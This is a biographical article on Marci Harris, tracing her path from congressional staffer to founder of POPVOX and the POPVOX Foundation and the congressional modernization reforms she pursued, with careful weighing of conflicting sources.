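# Marci Harris: From House Staffer to Founder of POPVOX and the POPVOX Foundation

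## Disaster recovery, law school and the health care bill, 2003 to 2010

Marci Harris is an American lawyer and former congressional staffer who co-founded POPVOX, Inc., a civic technology company, in 2010 and the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation in 2021. Civic technology is software meant to improve how government works or how people deal with it. According to the Harvard Ash Center's *Marci Harris*, she now trains, advises and builds tools for Congress, state legislatures and parliaments abroad, with a focus on artificial intelligence. She has dealt with Congress's technology problems first as a staffer, then as a company founder and later as an adviser, so her career helps show why those problems have lasted.

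Most of this account of Harris's early years comes from Harris herself or from short biographies of the kind speakers give their hosts. Official records confirm some details and correct others.

### Recovery work in Jackson

Harris's public career began with a tornado that struck Jackson, Tennessee, on 4 May 2003. Four forecasters at the local National Weather Service office, Howell, Garrett and colleagues (2004), give this date in *Memphis National Weather Service Perspective of the Severe Weather Outbreak*. The tornado was an F4, one step below the top of the Fujita scale of tornado damage, and it reached downtown Jackson, a city of about 59,700 people, at roughly 11:40 at night. Eleven people died. Constellation Research and Stanford Law School's *Marci Harris* also date the tornado to 2003, but Worth and Personal Democracy's *Marci Harris* date it to 2004. They can't mean a different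 storm, because South (2008), writing for the Tennessee Municipal League, lists Jackson's tornadoes as 1999, 2001, 2003 and 2008. Perhaps the recovery job ran into 2004 and the two dates got mixed up.

Harris had helped manage a small newspaper in the city and was then running the incumbent mayor's election campaign. According to Personal Democracy, the tornado struck the night before the vote, and the mayor told her to "find out what people need and get it." That task became a job as Tornado Recovery Coordinator.

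The Memphis Flyer reported that St. Luke's Episcopal Church, built in 1845, had lost its roof and half its sanctuary. A month after the storm, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in *Mobile Coordination Center Assists Jackson* (2003), counted 1,619 visits to the city's recovery centers, nearly two-thirds of the state's total. The fullest account of Harris's response is *Marci Harris, Popvox, Woman Entrepreneur*, a profile on Gotham Gal, an investor's blog. Harris dealt with FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Army Corps of Engineers. She went to Washington to bring in the Urban Land Institute, a research and education body for the property and planning professions, to draw up a rebuilding plan. She also persuaded private investors to match public money, and begged people not to leave a town that had only recently revived.

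Harris likes to joke that her "first startup was a town," and several biographies credit her with leading the rebuilding. "Coordinator" is a safer description, since the mayor gave her the job and much of the money came from government and private investors whom she had to bring together. It was still an unusual start for someone who would later work on legislation, because she first saw federal programs from the receiving end.

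### Law school and the internship

Harris earned a J.D., the standard American law degree, at the University of Memphis, then an LL.M., a one-year master's degree for people who already have a law degree, at American University in Washington. In *Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology* (2019), written testimony to a House committee, Harris dates the move to Washington to 2006. A J.D. normally takes three years, so Harris must have started law school within about a year of the storm and cannot have done full-time recovery work for much longer than that.

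She specialized in administrative law at American University, according to Personal Democracy. Administrative law governs how government agencies write regulations, decide individual cases and answer to the courts. It is useful in health policy work because Congress sets out Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities, in statute, then leaves an agency to write thousands of pages of rules on who gets paid, how much and on what evidence. A staffer who knows administrative law has some idea of how an agency will carry out a statute.

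Personal Democracy lists internships for Harris with the U.S. Attorney in Memphis, the chief judge of the federal district court for western Tennessee, and the House Ways and Means Committee. According to Harris's testimony, the last was with the committee's Health Subcommittee. That internship led to a job.

### Counsel to Pete Stark

House members and committees have separate staffs. Each member has a personal office, whose staff work only for that member. They answer mail, keep the schedule, talk to reporters, advise on votes and do casework, which means helping constituents who have problems with federal agencies. A committee is a group of members with authority over certain subjects. It holds hearings, amends bills in sessions called markups and sends some of them to the full House. Committee staff usually know one subject in great depth. The Ways and Means Committee covers taxes, trade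 and a large part of Medicare.

In her 2019 testimony, Harris recalled becoming "counsel in the chairman's personal office," covering tax, trade and health. The chairman was Pete Stark, a California Democrat who led the Health Subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. He presided over the subcommittee's hearing on 17 March 2009, recorded in *MedPAC's Annual March Report to the Congress on Medicare Payment Policy* (House Ways and Means Committee, 2009). Charles Rangel of New York chaired the full committee, which had met under him six days earlier (House Ways and Means Committee, 2009).

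House payroll data support the testimony. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Pete Stark (D-California, 13th)*, a private company's copy of the official spending record, lists 15 people on Stark's personal payroll between July and September 2009, including a chief of staff, a legislative director, a press secretary, two caseworkers and a single systems administrator. Harris is listed as a Legislative Assistant.

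That title sounds more junior than "counsel," but House offices use titles loosely, and Harris's pay suggests a more senior role. For those three months she received about 50 percent more than the office's other legislative assistant and only about eight percent less than the legislative director. LegiStorm warns that such figures can include bonuses, but they are consistent with a lawyer handling a senior policy portfolio.

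The start date of the counsel job is less certain. Personal Democracy and the MIT Legal Forum's *Marci Harris* put it in 2007, while Stanford Law School dates her work with the subcommittee from 2008 to 2010. Both could be right if her subcommittee assignments began some months into the job.

Those assignments concerned Medicare program integrity and transparency about payments to physicians. Program integrity means preventing payment of false or mistaken claims. Medicare pays an enormous number of bills quickly and has traditionally looked for fraud afterwards, a method called "pay and chase," so much of the policy work is deciding beforehand who may bill the program. Drug and device makers pay doctors for speeches, consulting, travel and meals, and a disclosure law lets patients and researchers see which doctors received payments and for what.

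### Did Harris draft the Affordable Care Act?

Many biographies connect Harris with the writing of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance coverage in the United States, but some connect her more closely than others. San Jose State University's *Marci Harris* places her on the House "Tri-Com" team "that drafted the Affordable Care Act." Worth calls her the "committee lead" on the law's transparency and anti-fraud measures. Constellation Research says more narrowly that she staffed the committee on program integrity and physician payment transparency. New America's *Marci Harris* mentions only tax, trade and health work for a senior Ways and Means member, not drafting.

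"Tri-Com" refers to the three House committees responsible for health policy: Ways and Means, Energy and Commerce, and Education and Labor. In 2009 they worked from a common bill, H.R. 3200. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Medicare Program Changes in H.R. 3200*, the bill was introduced on 14 July, and Ways and Means approved it on 16 July, Education and Labor on 17 July, and Energy and Commerce on 31 July. Each committee passed different amendments. The bill held scores of Medicare provisions, partly because its sponsors meant to pay for wider coverage with Medicare savings. House leaders merged the three versions into a new bill, H.R. 3962, which the House passed on 7 November by 220 votes to 215.

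That bill never became law. The Senate wrote its own, using the shell of an unrelated House tax bill, H.R. 3590, and passed it on 24 December. Negotiators would normally have combined the two, but in January 2010 Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the sixtieth vote they needed to end debate on a compromise. So the House accepted the Senate's text on 21 March, and both chambers made limited changes through a second bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. President Obama signed the main bill on 23 March.

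The phrase "drafted the Affordable Care Act" is therefore wrong if taken literally, because the House team drafted the House bill and the statute is mostly Senate text.

Provisions on both of Harris's subjects did become law, however. Title VI of the law is headed "Transparency and Program Integrity." It requires Medicare to screen doctors, suppliers and other providers according to the risk of fraud before they can bill, and allows a temporary freeze on new enrollments where fraud is widespread. Providers who discover an overpayment have 60 days to return it. Section 6002 requires drug and device manufacturers to report what they pay physicians and teaching hospitals, and the government now publishes those reports in a database called Open Payments. The second bill added money for fraud enforcement and let Medicare withhold payment for 90 days on some new equipment suppliers' first claims.

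The House bill had close counterparts to the screening powers, the 60-day rule and the payment disclosures, but that does not show that the final wording came from House staff. The Senate had its own disclosure bill, S. 301, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2009. A lobbying report filed with the U.S. Senate lists it alongside H.R. 3962 as bills that one group was trying to influence. People in both chambers wanted these measures, and there is no good way to tell which would have been dropped if the House had not pursued them.

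Whether Harris was a "committee lead" is harder to judge. Stark's personal office paid her in the quarter when all three committees approved H.R. 3200, and someone leading an issue for a committee would more often be on the committee's payroll. But chairs sometimes lend their own aides to committee work, and a subcommittee chairman had good reason to do so during the largest health bill in decades. In a July 2025 podcast interview, Rewiring the American Edge's *AI in Policy with Marci Harris* (2025), Harris described the period as working "for the Ways and Means Committee" on the Affordable Care Act. That may be a fair summary of her daily work, but her 2019 testimony to Congress is a better statement of who employed her.

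Even for the House bill, "drafted" needs some qualification, because policy staff decide what a provision should do and negotiate over it, and attorneys in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel generally write the statutory language. A defensible description is that Harris worked for the Health Subcommittee's chairman and, by her own account, handled program integrity and payment transparency in the House's health bill.

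She also left before health reform became law. Gotham Gal reports that Harris told the office she would leave once it had passed, and then left at the end of January 2010. Personal Democracy and TEDxMidAtlantic say she left in February. One date could be her last day at work and the other the start of her new venture. By either date both chambers had passed a bill, but the President did not sign one until several weeks later.

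### The list

In the 2019 testimony, Harris called the volume of mail about the health care bill "unprecedented for the time." In the 2025 interview, she recalled hearing from lobbying groups, advocacy groups and grassroots organizers, and said it was the first time Congress had received so much advocacy in digital form. No firm number exists to test "unprecedented," so it is a staffer's impression, though a plausible one given the bill. Harris told the committee that Congress had no accurate count of messages from outside advocacy services until the House introduced a common electronic delivery system in 2015; before that, researchers had to rely on what offices reported about themselves.

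The tools for dealing with the mail had not kept up. At law school Harris had taken notes on a laptop and searched for cases in Lexis and Westlaw, the two big legal databases. Congress ran on paper, and she compared the change to stepping back in time. The House's quarterly spending record, for example, filled three volumes and more than 3,000 pages, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not ask for it to go online until June 2009, according to *SOD At a Glance*, published by the House's Chief Administrative Officer.

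Harris started a list of things that better technology could fix, and it kept growing. According to Gotham Gal, she was the only policy person who came to weekly meetings on technology for staff, press secretaries and administrators. If that is accurate, the people who wrote legislation were leaving technology to colleagues who had little to do with legislation. Harris later testified that interns and junior staffers did most of the work with bad correspondence software but had almost no say in what an office bought.

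One item on the list grew into an idea for a single public website where organizations and constituents could post their views on any bill, in a form that congressional offices could process easily. Harris assumed, "naively" in her word, that Congress should build it, and went looking for the office responsible. She learned that she could build a system for House Democrats or one for Senate Republicans. The Architect of the Capitol looks after the buildings for everyone, but she could find no office that did the same for the digital infrastructure of both chambers and both parties. In 2019 she believed this was still true.

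The way Congress governs itself makes her finding plausible. Each chamber has its own officers, budget and rules. At a House Administration Committee oversight hearing during the same Congress, the chairman said the House's officers reported regularly to the committee, which has no authority over the Senate. Congress did have shared digital services, such as THOMAS, a public website for tracking bills in both chambers that the Library of Congress had run since 1995. Constituents could read bills on THOMAS but couldn't respond to them there. A tool for responding would have needed the agreement of both chambers and both parties, each of which bought its own technology. Harris decided to build one from outside Congress and left to start the company.

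## Building POPVOX as a public channel to Congress

By the time Harris left Stark's office, she had written a 12-page business plan and shown it to Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who had helped popularize the idea of Web 2.0. According to Gotham Gal, O'Reilly found the plan interesting and told her to come back when she was ready. Technical.ly (2014) reported that he later became the company's first angel investor.

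Harris had also found two co-founders. Rachna Choudhry had lobbied for the National Partnership for Women & Families and other nonprofits, and knew how hard it was to find real constituents willing to tell Congress their stories. Joshua Tauberer had created GovTrack, a website that pulled together scattered public records on bills and votes. Harris wrote in a launch post on the POPVOX blog that GovTrack's data powered almost every site with bill information, so she called Tauberer while her concept was "still fuzzy." They took the name POPVOX from *vox populi*, the voice of the people.

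### Starting a company

Harris moved to California in 2010 to learn how startups worked. The investor Paul Martino taught her about them in exchange for lessons in politics. Two weeks after reaching San Francisco, she entered a startup competition, having learned PowerPoint the day before. Her presentation confused both judges, so she explained the idea again on a whiteboard. One of them called it the Craigslist of politics and said she was far too early, but he liked it enough to introduce her to a law firm.

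The company began testing its site in November 2010 and opened it fully in January 2011. That March, it won the Social Media category of the Microsoft BizSpark Accelerator, a startup contest at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. According to the POPVOX announcement, more than 400 companies applied and 32 became finalists. Each finalist had five minutes to pitch to judges from the technology industry. The prize was good publicity, but the site had been fully open for only two months, so the judges can't have known whether it influenced Congress.

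MIT Solve's *POPVOX / Local*, a later entry in a program for social ventures, comes closest to explaining why the founders chose a company over a nonprofit. It describes POPVOX as a "civic startup" whose board gives its civic mission equal weight with building a sustainable business and returning value to investors. That explains how the founders meant to run a company, but not why they wanted one.

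POPVOX was hard to finance. In PBS NewsHour's *Civic Startups Introduce New Technology to Government* (2012), another founder said investors saw only a small market for products about government and policy. POPVOX let the public use its site free and charged advocacy organizations for a widget, a form they could put on their own websites. By September 2014 it had 20 to 25 paying customers, from the Children's Tumor Foundation to the conservative group Heritage Action for America, and the widget typically cost $500 or more a month. At $500 each, the widgets would have brought in little more than $10,000 a month, not much for a staff of seven.

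### One constituent and one bill

To comment on a bill through POPVOX, a constituent first finds the bill's page and chooses to support or oppose it. In 2013, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers drew the most comments on the site. Harris told Socialbrite that grassroots messages were heartfelt but "really unfocused," with requests like saving the whales. A staffer can't do much with such a message, but making people choose a bill gave the office a specific request.

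The constituent then wrote her message. On The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2011), a Washington radio program, Tauberer said Harris had learned in Congress that messages work best when they give a bill number, take a clear position and tell a personal story. The site gave users guidance on what to include and some opening text. Anyone who didn't want to write could just register a position, which the site still counted.

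To send the message, she needs an account with her real name and full street address. A ZIP code isn't enough because congressional districts cut across ZIP code boundaries, according to POPVOX's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CiviCRM, which makes contact-management software for nonprofits, told its users that the site also checked postal and email addresses. Lawmakers had complained that they couldn't tell whether online messages came from their own district, or even from real people.

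A user's representative receives her name and address with her comment, but other visitors to the site can read the comment without learning who she is. Tauberer wanted comments to be public so that other citizens, reporters and congressional offices could read them, even if the staff of the user's own representative did not. But Brad Fitch, then head of the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, said on the same program that he had read many letters on Capitol Hill that he wouldn't want the public to see. Hiding names dealt with part of this problem. Tauberer acknowledged that people with a personal story could send it through the member's website instead, though he would rather they used POPVOX.

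POPVOX sends a constituent's message only to the people who represent her. POPVOX's *Members of Congress only want to hear from constituents (no one else.)* explains why. Staffers who sort the mail pull out letters from other districts and forward them to the right office, usually unread, a practice called "professional courtesy." Offices have limited staff, and rules restrict how they spend official money on people they don't represent. This leaves the constituent with no direct way to reach, say, the chair of the committee handling the bill. The founders worked around this by letting anyone view comments by state and district, so that the chair's staff or hometown newspaper could see what people there thought.

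Accounts conflict on how POPVOX delivered comments to Congress. The company's March 2011 announcement described electronic delivery, while Gotham Gal wrote in 2012 that the company printed out comments and got them to Congress. Socialbrite mentioned the contact forms on congressional websites, and Technical.ly wrote in 2014 that POPVOX "painstakingly" emailed each comment. The company probably used several methods, since the House did not yet have its common delivery system. It later also offered delivery as a paid service to other advocacy vendors.

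Finally, the site adds her opposition to a public report on the bill, with charts, maps and organizations' position statements, all sortable by state or district. Harris called it "an independent metric of what people are telling Congress." Before POPVOX, the public could do little to check a congressional office's claims about its mail.

But the totals covered only people who chose to use the site. More than 14,000 users, 98 percent of those who commented, opposed the background-check bill in a year when national polls generally found large majorities in favor of wider checks. A staffer could learn from the count that opponents were motivated, but would have been badly wrong to take it for public opinion. An organization with a widget and a long mailing list could skew the count further.

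### Did the messages matter?

The site reached many people, according to figures from the company or its founders. An early TEDxMidAtlantic biography credits it with more than 500,000 messages from users in every congressional district. PBS NewsHour reported 130,000 users in July 2012, and Technical.ly reported close to 400,000 in September 2014. The Technical.ly article also says users weighed in on "more than 1.7 million bills," which must mean positions on bills, because Congress considers far fewer bills than that. In testimony in 2019, Harris cited "millions of messages" and position statements from thousands of organizations.

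DemCom, the House Democrats' internal network, integrated POPVOX in July 2012, and the Library of Congress began archiving the site's public comments in June 2014. Still, POPVOX carried a small share of the messages sent to the House. Harris testified that the House received 8.8 million messages from all outside services in 2016 and 28 million in 2017.

Fitch cited a survey in which 97 percent of congressional staff said individualized messages would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member. The result is encouraging for POPVOX, but staffers have good reason to say they listen to constituents, and the survey doesn't show whether mail sent through POPVOX changed any lawmaker's mind.

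*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) reports an experiment that gives a better idea of which messages staffers notice. In August 2016, political scientists asked 101 senior staffers from 91 congressional offices to imagine receiving letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was similar, and who had sent them. Staffers then rated on four-point scales how likely they were to mention the letters to their boss and how much the letters would matter in their advice.

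Going from two letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.92 points and the letters' weight in the advice by 0.55 points. Going from 20 to 200 raised the likelihood of a mention by only another 0.44 points, a borderline statistically significant result, and the researchers found no clear change in the letters' weight. Letters with similar wording scored about half a point lower on both measures. Only about four in ten staffers considered the letters even somewhat representative of their constituents.

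The researchers also interviewed 18 senior staffers in 2017, who said they paid little attention to online advocacy campaigns. One chief of staff recalled answering a form email, only for the constituent to reply that they had never written. The House's common delivery system may have unintentionally added to this inattention, because it delivers campaign mail through a separate channel that offices can easily discount.

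None of this research tested POPVOX messages, and fewer than one in ten of the staffers invited to take the survey responded. Still, the findings suggest that Harris was right to ask for personal stories and proof of residence. Twenty distinct letters from the district could have considerable influence, so a site that helped people write them was useful. But the business depended on organizations that wanted to mobilize their supporters, and the more those supporters' messages looked like a campaign, the less attention staff were likely to give them.

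### The turn to staff and committees

Harris judged POPVOX fairly harshly in the 2025 interview with Rewiring the American Edge. She said the founders had thought they would "solve all the problems of Congress with a website." They delivered millions of messages but didn't achieve their goal of helping people understand what was happening in Congress. She also recalled "frequent flyers" whose advocacy on the site was "not super productive."

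An open channel attracts people who already have strong views and time to spare. Harris joked to the House committee in 2019 that nobody writes to Congress to say they feel very moderate about an issue and would like their representative to use their best judgment. Better software for sending messages does little to bring in people with moderate views, and it can give those who already write often a bigger share of a staffer's day.

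Around 2017 the company began working more directly with committees and staff, building prototypes to help them get useful information. This fit the staff interviews, in which offices described seeking the views of people a bill would affect, often through organized groups. A committee that asks for comments at least has a reason to read them. In February 2020 E&E News reported, in an item on POPVOX's press page, that Representatives Raúl Grijalva and Donald McEachin had used the platform to gather comments on an environmental justice bill.

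The company kept its public site and had been extending it to the states. POPVOX's *News & Media* lists an October 2016 Knoxville newspaper story about a legislative tool for Tennessee. Microsoft's *Building a New America* (2018), a profile of Harris, describes the platform as covering state bills and connecting people with state lawmakers.

### LegiDash

The most ambitious product of this period was LegiDash, which combined a dashboard for congressional staff with a small social network. Democracy Fund, a foundation that supports work on American democracy, paid for it through a grant to the Tides Foundation. Chris Nehls saw the grant as an experiment in building technology that the market would not. *Congress Needs Modern Tech to Keep Up with Constituents' Needs* (Nehls, 2018) explains that companies can make far more money helping millions of people contact Congress than helping a few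 hundred offices answer them, and that vendors must get through an opaque approval process before they can sell to those offices.

LegiDash gave staff a calendar, a directory and a bill tracker. Democracy Fund's *POPVOX LegiDash Fund* also describes a free portal where staff could group and answer messages sent through POPVOX. The social network differed from Facebook, which many offices were using to talk to constituents. Lawmakers could post updates or positions on bills. Anyone could follow and read these posts, but only a lawmaker's constituents could reply. The company did not use a ranking algorithm to determine who saw a post, and it sold neither advertising nor user data, so it had no reason to promote posts that drew clicks by making people angry.

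The lawmaker now raised a subject and then heard from people in the district, whereas on the original site constituents had written first, whenever a bill or an advocacy group prompted them. LegiDash therefore depended on lawmakers posting. An office would have to maintain another account, and constituents had little reason to join until their representative did.

There is little evidence of LegiDash's results. Harris told the House committee in June 2019 that it was a first step and, like the original POPVOX, not a panacea. MIT Solve described it as in beta, with plans to test a version for school boards, cities and counties, called POPVOX Local, in several places. Neither account gives the number of participating offices or replies. The company now uses the LegiDash name for customizable office tools for lawmakers and their staff. The product's description no longer mentions the network,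 perhaps because it never attracted enough lawmakers or because the company changed its strategy.

### Rebuilding for AI

Looking back on its early work, the company writes on its newest About page that "The deeper problem was not engagement; it was capacity," meaning that legislatures lacked the staff, tools and information to use what the public sent them. The team created the POPVOX Foundation in 2021 to work on that problem. The company relaunched its own site in 2026 after concluding that AI could now read and organize legislative records on a scale that small staffs could not.

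POPVOX's plans have changed even during the relaunch. On an earlier About page from 2026, the company promised a "public layer for modern lawmaking" that would connect bills with hearings, witnesses, organizations and legislative histories. On the newer page, it puts legislatures first, offering them "institutional AI," its term for systems that organize records, find connections and draft starting points for people to work on. Only authorized people would take official actions, which matters in a legislature because voters elect its members to make decisions.

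POPVOX's new home page, *Infrastructure for modern lawmaking*, offers the revised LegiDash to lawmakers and a research tool called Arxivix to nonprofits, academics and journalists. A third product, POPVOX Data, publishes connected public records with their sources and known gaps. These products are built on a data system called ParlLink, according to POPVOX's *Team*. The home page and the newest About page describe the tools' purposes but don't name a legislature that uses them or report their accuracy. Accuracy matters because a tool that links a witness to the wrong organization could mislead a committee.

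The company is also looking beyond Congress. In 2026 POPVOX announced that Anne Meeker, a former congressional casework director, was returning from the Foundation to build AI tools for state and local governments. She moved after 17 March, when she submitted *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework* (Meeker, 2026) while still at the Foundation. The new market has thousands of potential customers, but the company will have to sell to each government separately. O'Reilly and Choudhry remain on the board. Because Harris runs both the company and the Foundation, a legislature that takes advice from one and buys software from the other will need to keep the two relationships separate.

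## Reforming Congress from outside: fellowships, testimony and the POPVOX Foundation

While the company was turning toward committees and staff, Harris began to teach, write and testify about Congress as an institution.

### Fellowships and teaching

Harris first held two fellowships. New America, a think tank, describes her as one of the first Technology and Democracy Fellows at Harvard's Ash Center, and San Jose State University dates that fellowship to 2016. New America also lists her as a 2016 fellow in its California program, while San Jose State and an older POPVOX biography give the year as 2017. New America is probably the better source on its own program, but both dates could be right if the fellowship ran across the two years. The biographies don't mention any work that came out of either fellowship.

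They do describe a 2018 project in which Harris led a team from the nonprofit People-Centered Internet that wrote recovery recommendations for the government of Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria had wrecked the island the year before, so Harris was again working on disaster recovery, the subject that had started her career in Jackson.

According to the Ash Center, she also taught public policy and government at the University of San Francisco's School of Management and at San Jose State, and civic technology at the University of California, Berkeley. The older POPVOX biography places the Berkeley job in the Haas School of Business. None of these biographies gives dates for the courses.

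The academic connection that led most directly to Congress was with the American Political Science Association, the main professional body for political scientists in the United States. Harris joined the technology and innovation subcommittee of its task force on congressional reform. The subcommittee wrote recommendations for a new House committee.

### A committee to study Congress

The House created the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress in 2019. It had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, although the majority party normally gives itself more seats on a committee. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, chaired it, with Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, as vice chair. The committee could hold hearings and make recommendations but couldn't send bills to the House floor, so other committees and House officers had to carry out most of what it proposed.

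Harris and Daniel Schuman, a longtime campaigner for open government, discussed the committee about five years after it started, in the FEDtalk podcast interview *Congress as First Branch, Once Again*. Schuman recalled that at one of its first hearings the committee asked other members what they wanted, and dozens came. Some complained about the budget process, and others about spending half as much time traveling to and from Washington as working there. The House had meant the committee to last a year, but it ran for four.

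Groups outside Congress had pushed for such a committee, and once it existed they coordinated what they sent it. Harris calls them a "cohort" rather than a coalition because they didn't agree on everything. They included the Bipartisan Policy Center, the free-market R Street Institute and the Congressional Management Foundation. One person could speak to the committee on a given subject so that its staff didn't "have to hear from 35 of us."

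### The 2019 testimony

Harris testified on 5 June 2019 at a hearing about constituent engagement. Her main argument was that "Correspondence volume is not the problem; technology is." She told the committee that any other industry would be glad to have so much input from its customers. She said offices could learn something even from form letters and scripted phone calls, and that a factual reply could build trust. In her view, offices saw the mail as a burden because they lacked the tools to learn from it.

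Messages from outside services more than tripled, from 8.8 million in 2016 to 28 million in 2017. The House has 441 member offices, including six for the delegates and the resident commissioner, who cannot cast final votes on bills. Each office therefore received an average of about 20,000 of these messages in 2016 and roughly 63,000 in 2017, or about 240 every weekday in 2017. In an office with 15 people on the payroll, as Stark's had in 2009, the 2017 average would be more than 4,000 messages a year per person. These figures exclude letters, phone calls and messages sent through members' own websites.

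Some of the increase may come from how messages were counted. The figures come from the House's common delivery system, and advocacy vendors may still have been moving onto it in 2016. Harris presented the whole increase as growth in messages.

Her diagnosis also leaves out the problem of trust. Harris acknowledged that some groups generate messages mainly to build email lists or keep activists engaged for fundraising. Better software could sort those messages faster, but staff would still have good reason to doubt that the messages represented the district. The experiment with congressional staffers described earlier also suggests that the problem is partly one of trust, not only technology.

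Harris's testimony about vendors holds up better. Congress has 541 offices, including the Senate's 100, and each buys its own system for managing mail. Harris called this a "low-margin, resource-limited market with high switching costs," served by a few vendors under little competitive pressure. Changing vendors means moving constituent records and retraining staff, so offices tend to keep the one they have. She said vendors saved their occasional improvements for the arrival of new members, who had not yet chosen a system. She did not expect the market to fix this on its own.

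### Five recommendations and what became of them

Harris attached five recommendations, and the one on vendors was the most detailed. She wanted the House's Chief Administrative Officer, who oversees its technology, to hold yearly information sessions for new companies and explain the approval process clearly. Offices would rate their vendors twice a year. A vendor that fell below a minimum score would go on probation and could then lose its approval to sell to the House.

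The Select Committee proposed something similar but milder. Its recommendations included a customer satisfaction portal on the House's internal website where members and staff could rate vendors, according to R Street Institute's *The 116th House of Representatives’ Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*. Dreier Roundtable's *Recommendations of the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* also lists changes to vendor approval and letting offices test new technology. A ratings portal helps an office avoid a bad vendor, but under Harris's minimum score, a vendor could have lost all its House customers at once.

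Harris also asked for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and committees, to write one-page, nonpartisan explanations of current issues. Each would have a permanent web address that an office could paste into its replies, and staff could request new topics as mail about them began to arrive. She said constituents and staffers asked POPVOX for such explanations more than almost anything else. The committee recommended a "rapid response" program for these fact sheets. In March 2024, nearly five years after the testimony, the Levin Center (2024), which promotes legislative oversight, still listed it as only partly implemented.

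Another recommendation was to preserve the rules on franking, the privilege that lets members send official mail at public expense. The rules keep campaign material out of official communications, and at the time they barred an office from sending more than 500 copies of the same unsolicited email. Many staffers find the franking reviews slow, but Harris saw the rules as a defense against disinformation and wanted to extend them. In *How 18th century rules for congressional 'mail' could work in the 21st*, she proposed a "digital frank," a token attached to a video or document to prove that it came from a congressional office and had not been altered. She wrote that the technology existed, but that it was an open question whether Congress would see this kind of security as its job.

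The two remaining recommendations concerned data. One was that federal agencies accept casework from Congress electronically, through software connections that would also let an office track each case. The House could ask for this, but the agencies would have to build the connections. The other was that the House publish more from its common delivery system, such as keywords or a list of subject lines, so the public could see what people were writing to Congress about. It is unclear whether the House did so.

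The committee took up Harris's ideas on vendors and fact sheets, at least in part, but it may not have got them from her. The political science task force, the other outside groups and dozens of members were also making suggestions, and complaints about bad software were common.

The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress passed 97 recommendations in its first Congress, according to Dreier Roundtable's *From the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, and 202 by the time it closed at the end of 2022. Its members wrote in their last report that they did not want a list that would "sit on a shelf and gather dust." They recommended a permanent successor, and in 2023 the Committee on House Administration set up a Subcommittee on Modernization. By December 2025 it was called the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation, the name used in Wilson's testimony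 for the Foundation, *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025).

That month the parent committee, the Committee on House Administration, reported in its *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) that 132 of the 202 recommendations were closed. Some of those were never carried out. The committee's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress* shows that the subcommittee gave a proposal to pay House staff twice a month instead of monthly the status "Closed-Not Implemented." The count of 132 therefore overstates how much has changed, though the record is more useful than most because it includes failures.

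### Letting Congress work remotely

The pandemic gave the reformers an opening in March 2020, and Harris and Schuman, who then worked for the advocacy group Demand Progress, wrote two articles that month calling for emergency rules. One was "In This Emergency, Let Congress Work Remotely," in The Bulwark. In April, Microsoft, Zoom and a group of former lawmakers tested a remote hearing, according to a Bloomberg Law headline in POPVOX's *News & Media*. Roll Call reported the same month that organizations wanted remote floor and committee debate as well as remote voting.

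The House made some of these changes. It began accepting bills and committee reports electronically, with digital signatures, instead of having staff carry paper copies to the Capitol. On 15 May 2020 it adopted H.Res. 965, which let committees meet by video and let absent members vote by proxy, by telling a colleague in the chamber how to vote. Floor debate stayed in the chamber. Proxy voting ended in January 2023, when Republicans took control of the House, but members can still submit bills electronically.

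Harris and Schuman later wrote that changes they had sought for ten years had in some cases "happened over a weekend." Congress acted mainly because of the virus, but the events also fit well with Harris's theory of how ideas get into Congress. Someone writes a long report, it goes unused for two years, and then a staffer looks for it in an emergency. By 2020 the reformers had their proposals ready and could take them to the Select Committee.

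### A separate nonprofit

By then much of this work had little to do with selling software. The company was convening reformers, advising committees, publishing and training. Harris said in the FEDtalk interview that this had become "massive mission creep." In 2021 she and her colleagues moved the work into a new nonprofit, the POPVOX Foundation. Anne Meeker, who had joined the company in 2020, helped make the decision. According to POPVOX, Harris has called the Foundation "a charitable home" for work that helps legislatures serve their constituents.

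The company builds products for legislatures, organizations and the public. The Foundation does research, training and direct work with legislatures. As a public charity, it can take grants and tax-deductible gifts, which must have made fundraising simpler. Democracy Fund had needed an intermediary for its LegiDash grant, but Democracy Fund's *POPVOX Foundation* lists the new nonprofit as a direct grantee.

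The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large private funder with a program on Congress, was an early backer of the POPVOX Foundation. The Hewlett Foundation's *POPVOX Foundation* records a two-year grant of $300,000, awarded on 21 April 2021, to help Congress and the executive branch communicate with the public and use modern technology. It was an "expenditure responsibility" grant, which requires the funder to monitor how the recipient spends the money. Private foundations often use such grants for groups without public charity status. In March 2022 Hewlett gave another $300,000 over two years for general support, which the POPVOX Foundation could spend as it saw fit.

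Schuman and his team from Demand Progress joined the Foundation around 2023 and brought their newsletter on Congress, First Branch Forecast. Demand Progress' *Announcing a New Home for First Branch Forecast* traces the partnership back nearly 15 years, to when Harris was a congressional staffer with a plan to change how constituents reach Congress. In 2024 the Foundation took in $1.4 million, 76 percent more than the year before, and spent $1.6 million, according to Lucido Data, which summarizes nonprofits' tax filings.

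### Casework as data

Training and reports on AI now take up much of the Foundation's time, but some of its most practical work is on casework. Meeker had run constituent services for Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts. At the Foundation she created Casework Navigator, a program and newsletter for staffers who handle casework.

Caseworkers learn a lot about how federal agencies perform. Suppose an agency changes a form and thousands of people stop getting their benefits on time. Each congressional office might hear from five or ten of them, and a caseworker would fix those cases one by one. Across all 441 House offices, that could be several thousand complaints about the same form, enough to alert the committee that oversees the agency. But each office keeps its own records, often with its own labels for the same problem, so nobody adds up the complaints.

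Meeker testified about casework to the Select Committee. POPVOX says her testimony inspired recommendations that led to CaseCompass, a House project to combine and organize incoming casework. The company dates the testimony to 2022 in one announcement and to 2024 on its team page. The earlier date must be right, since the committee closed at the end of 2022.

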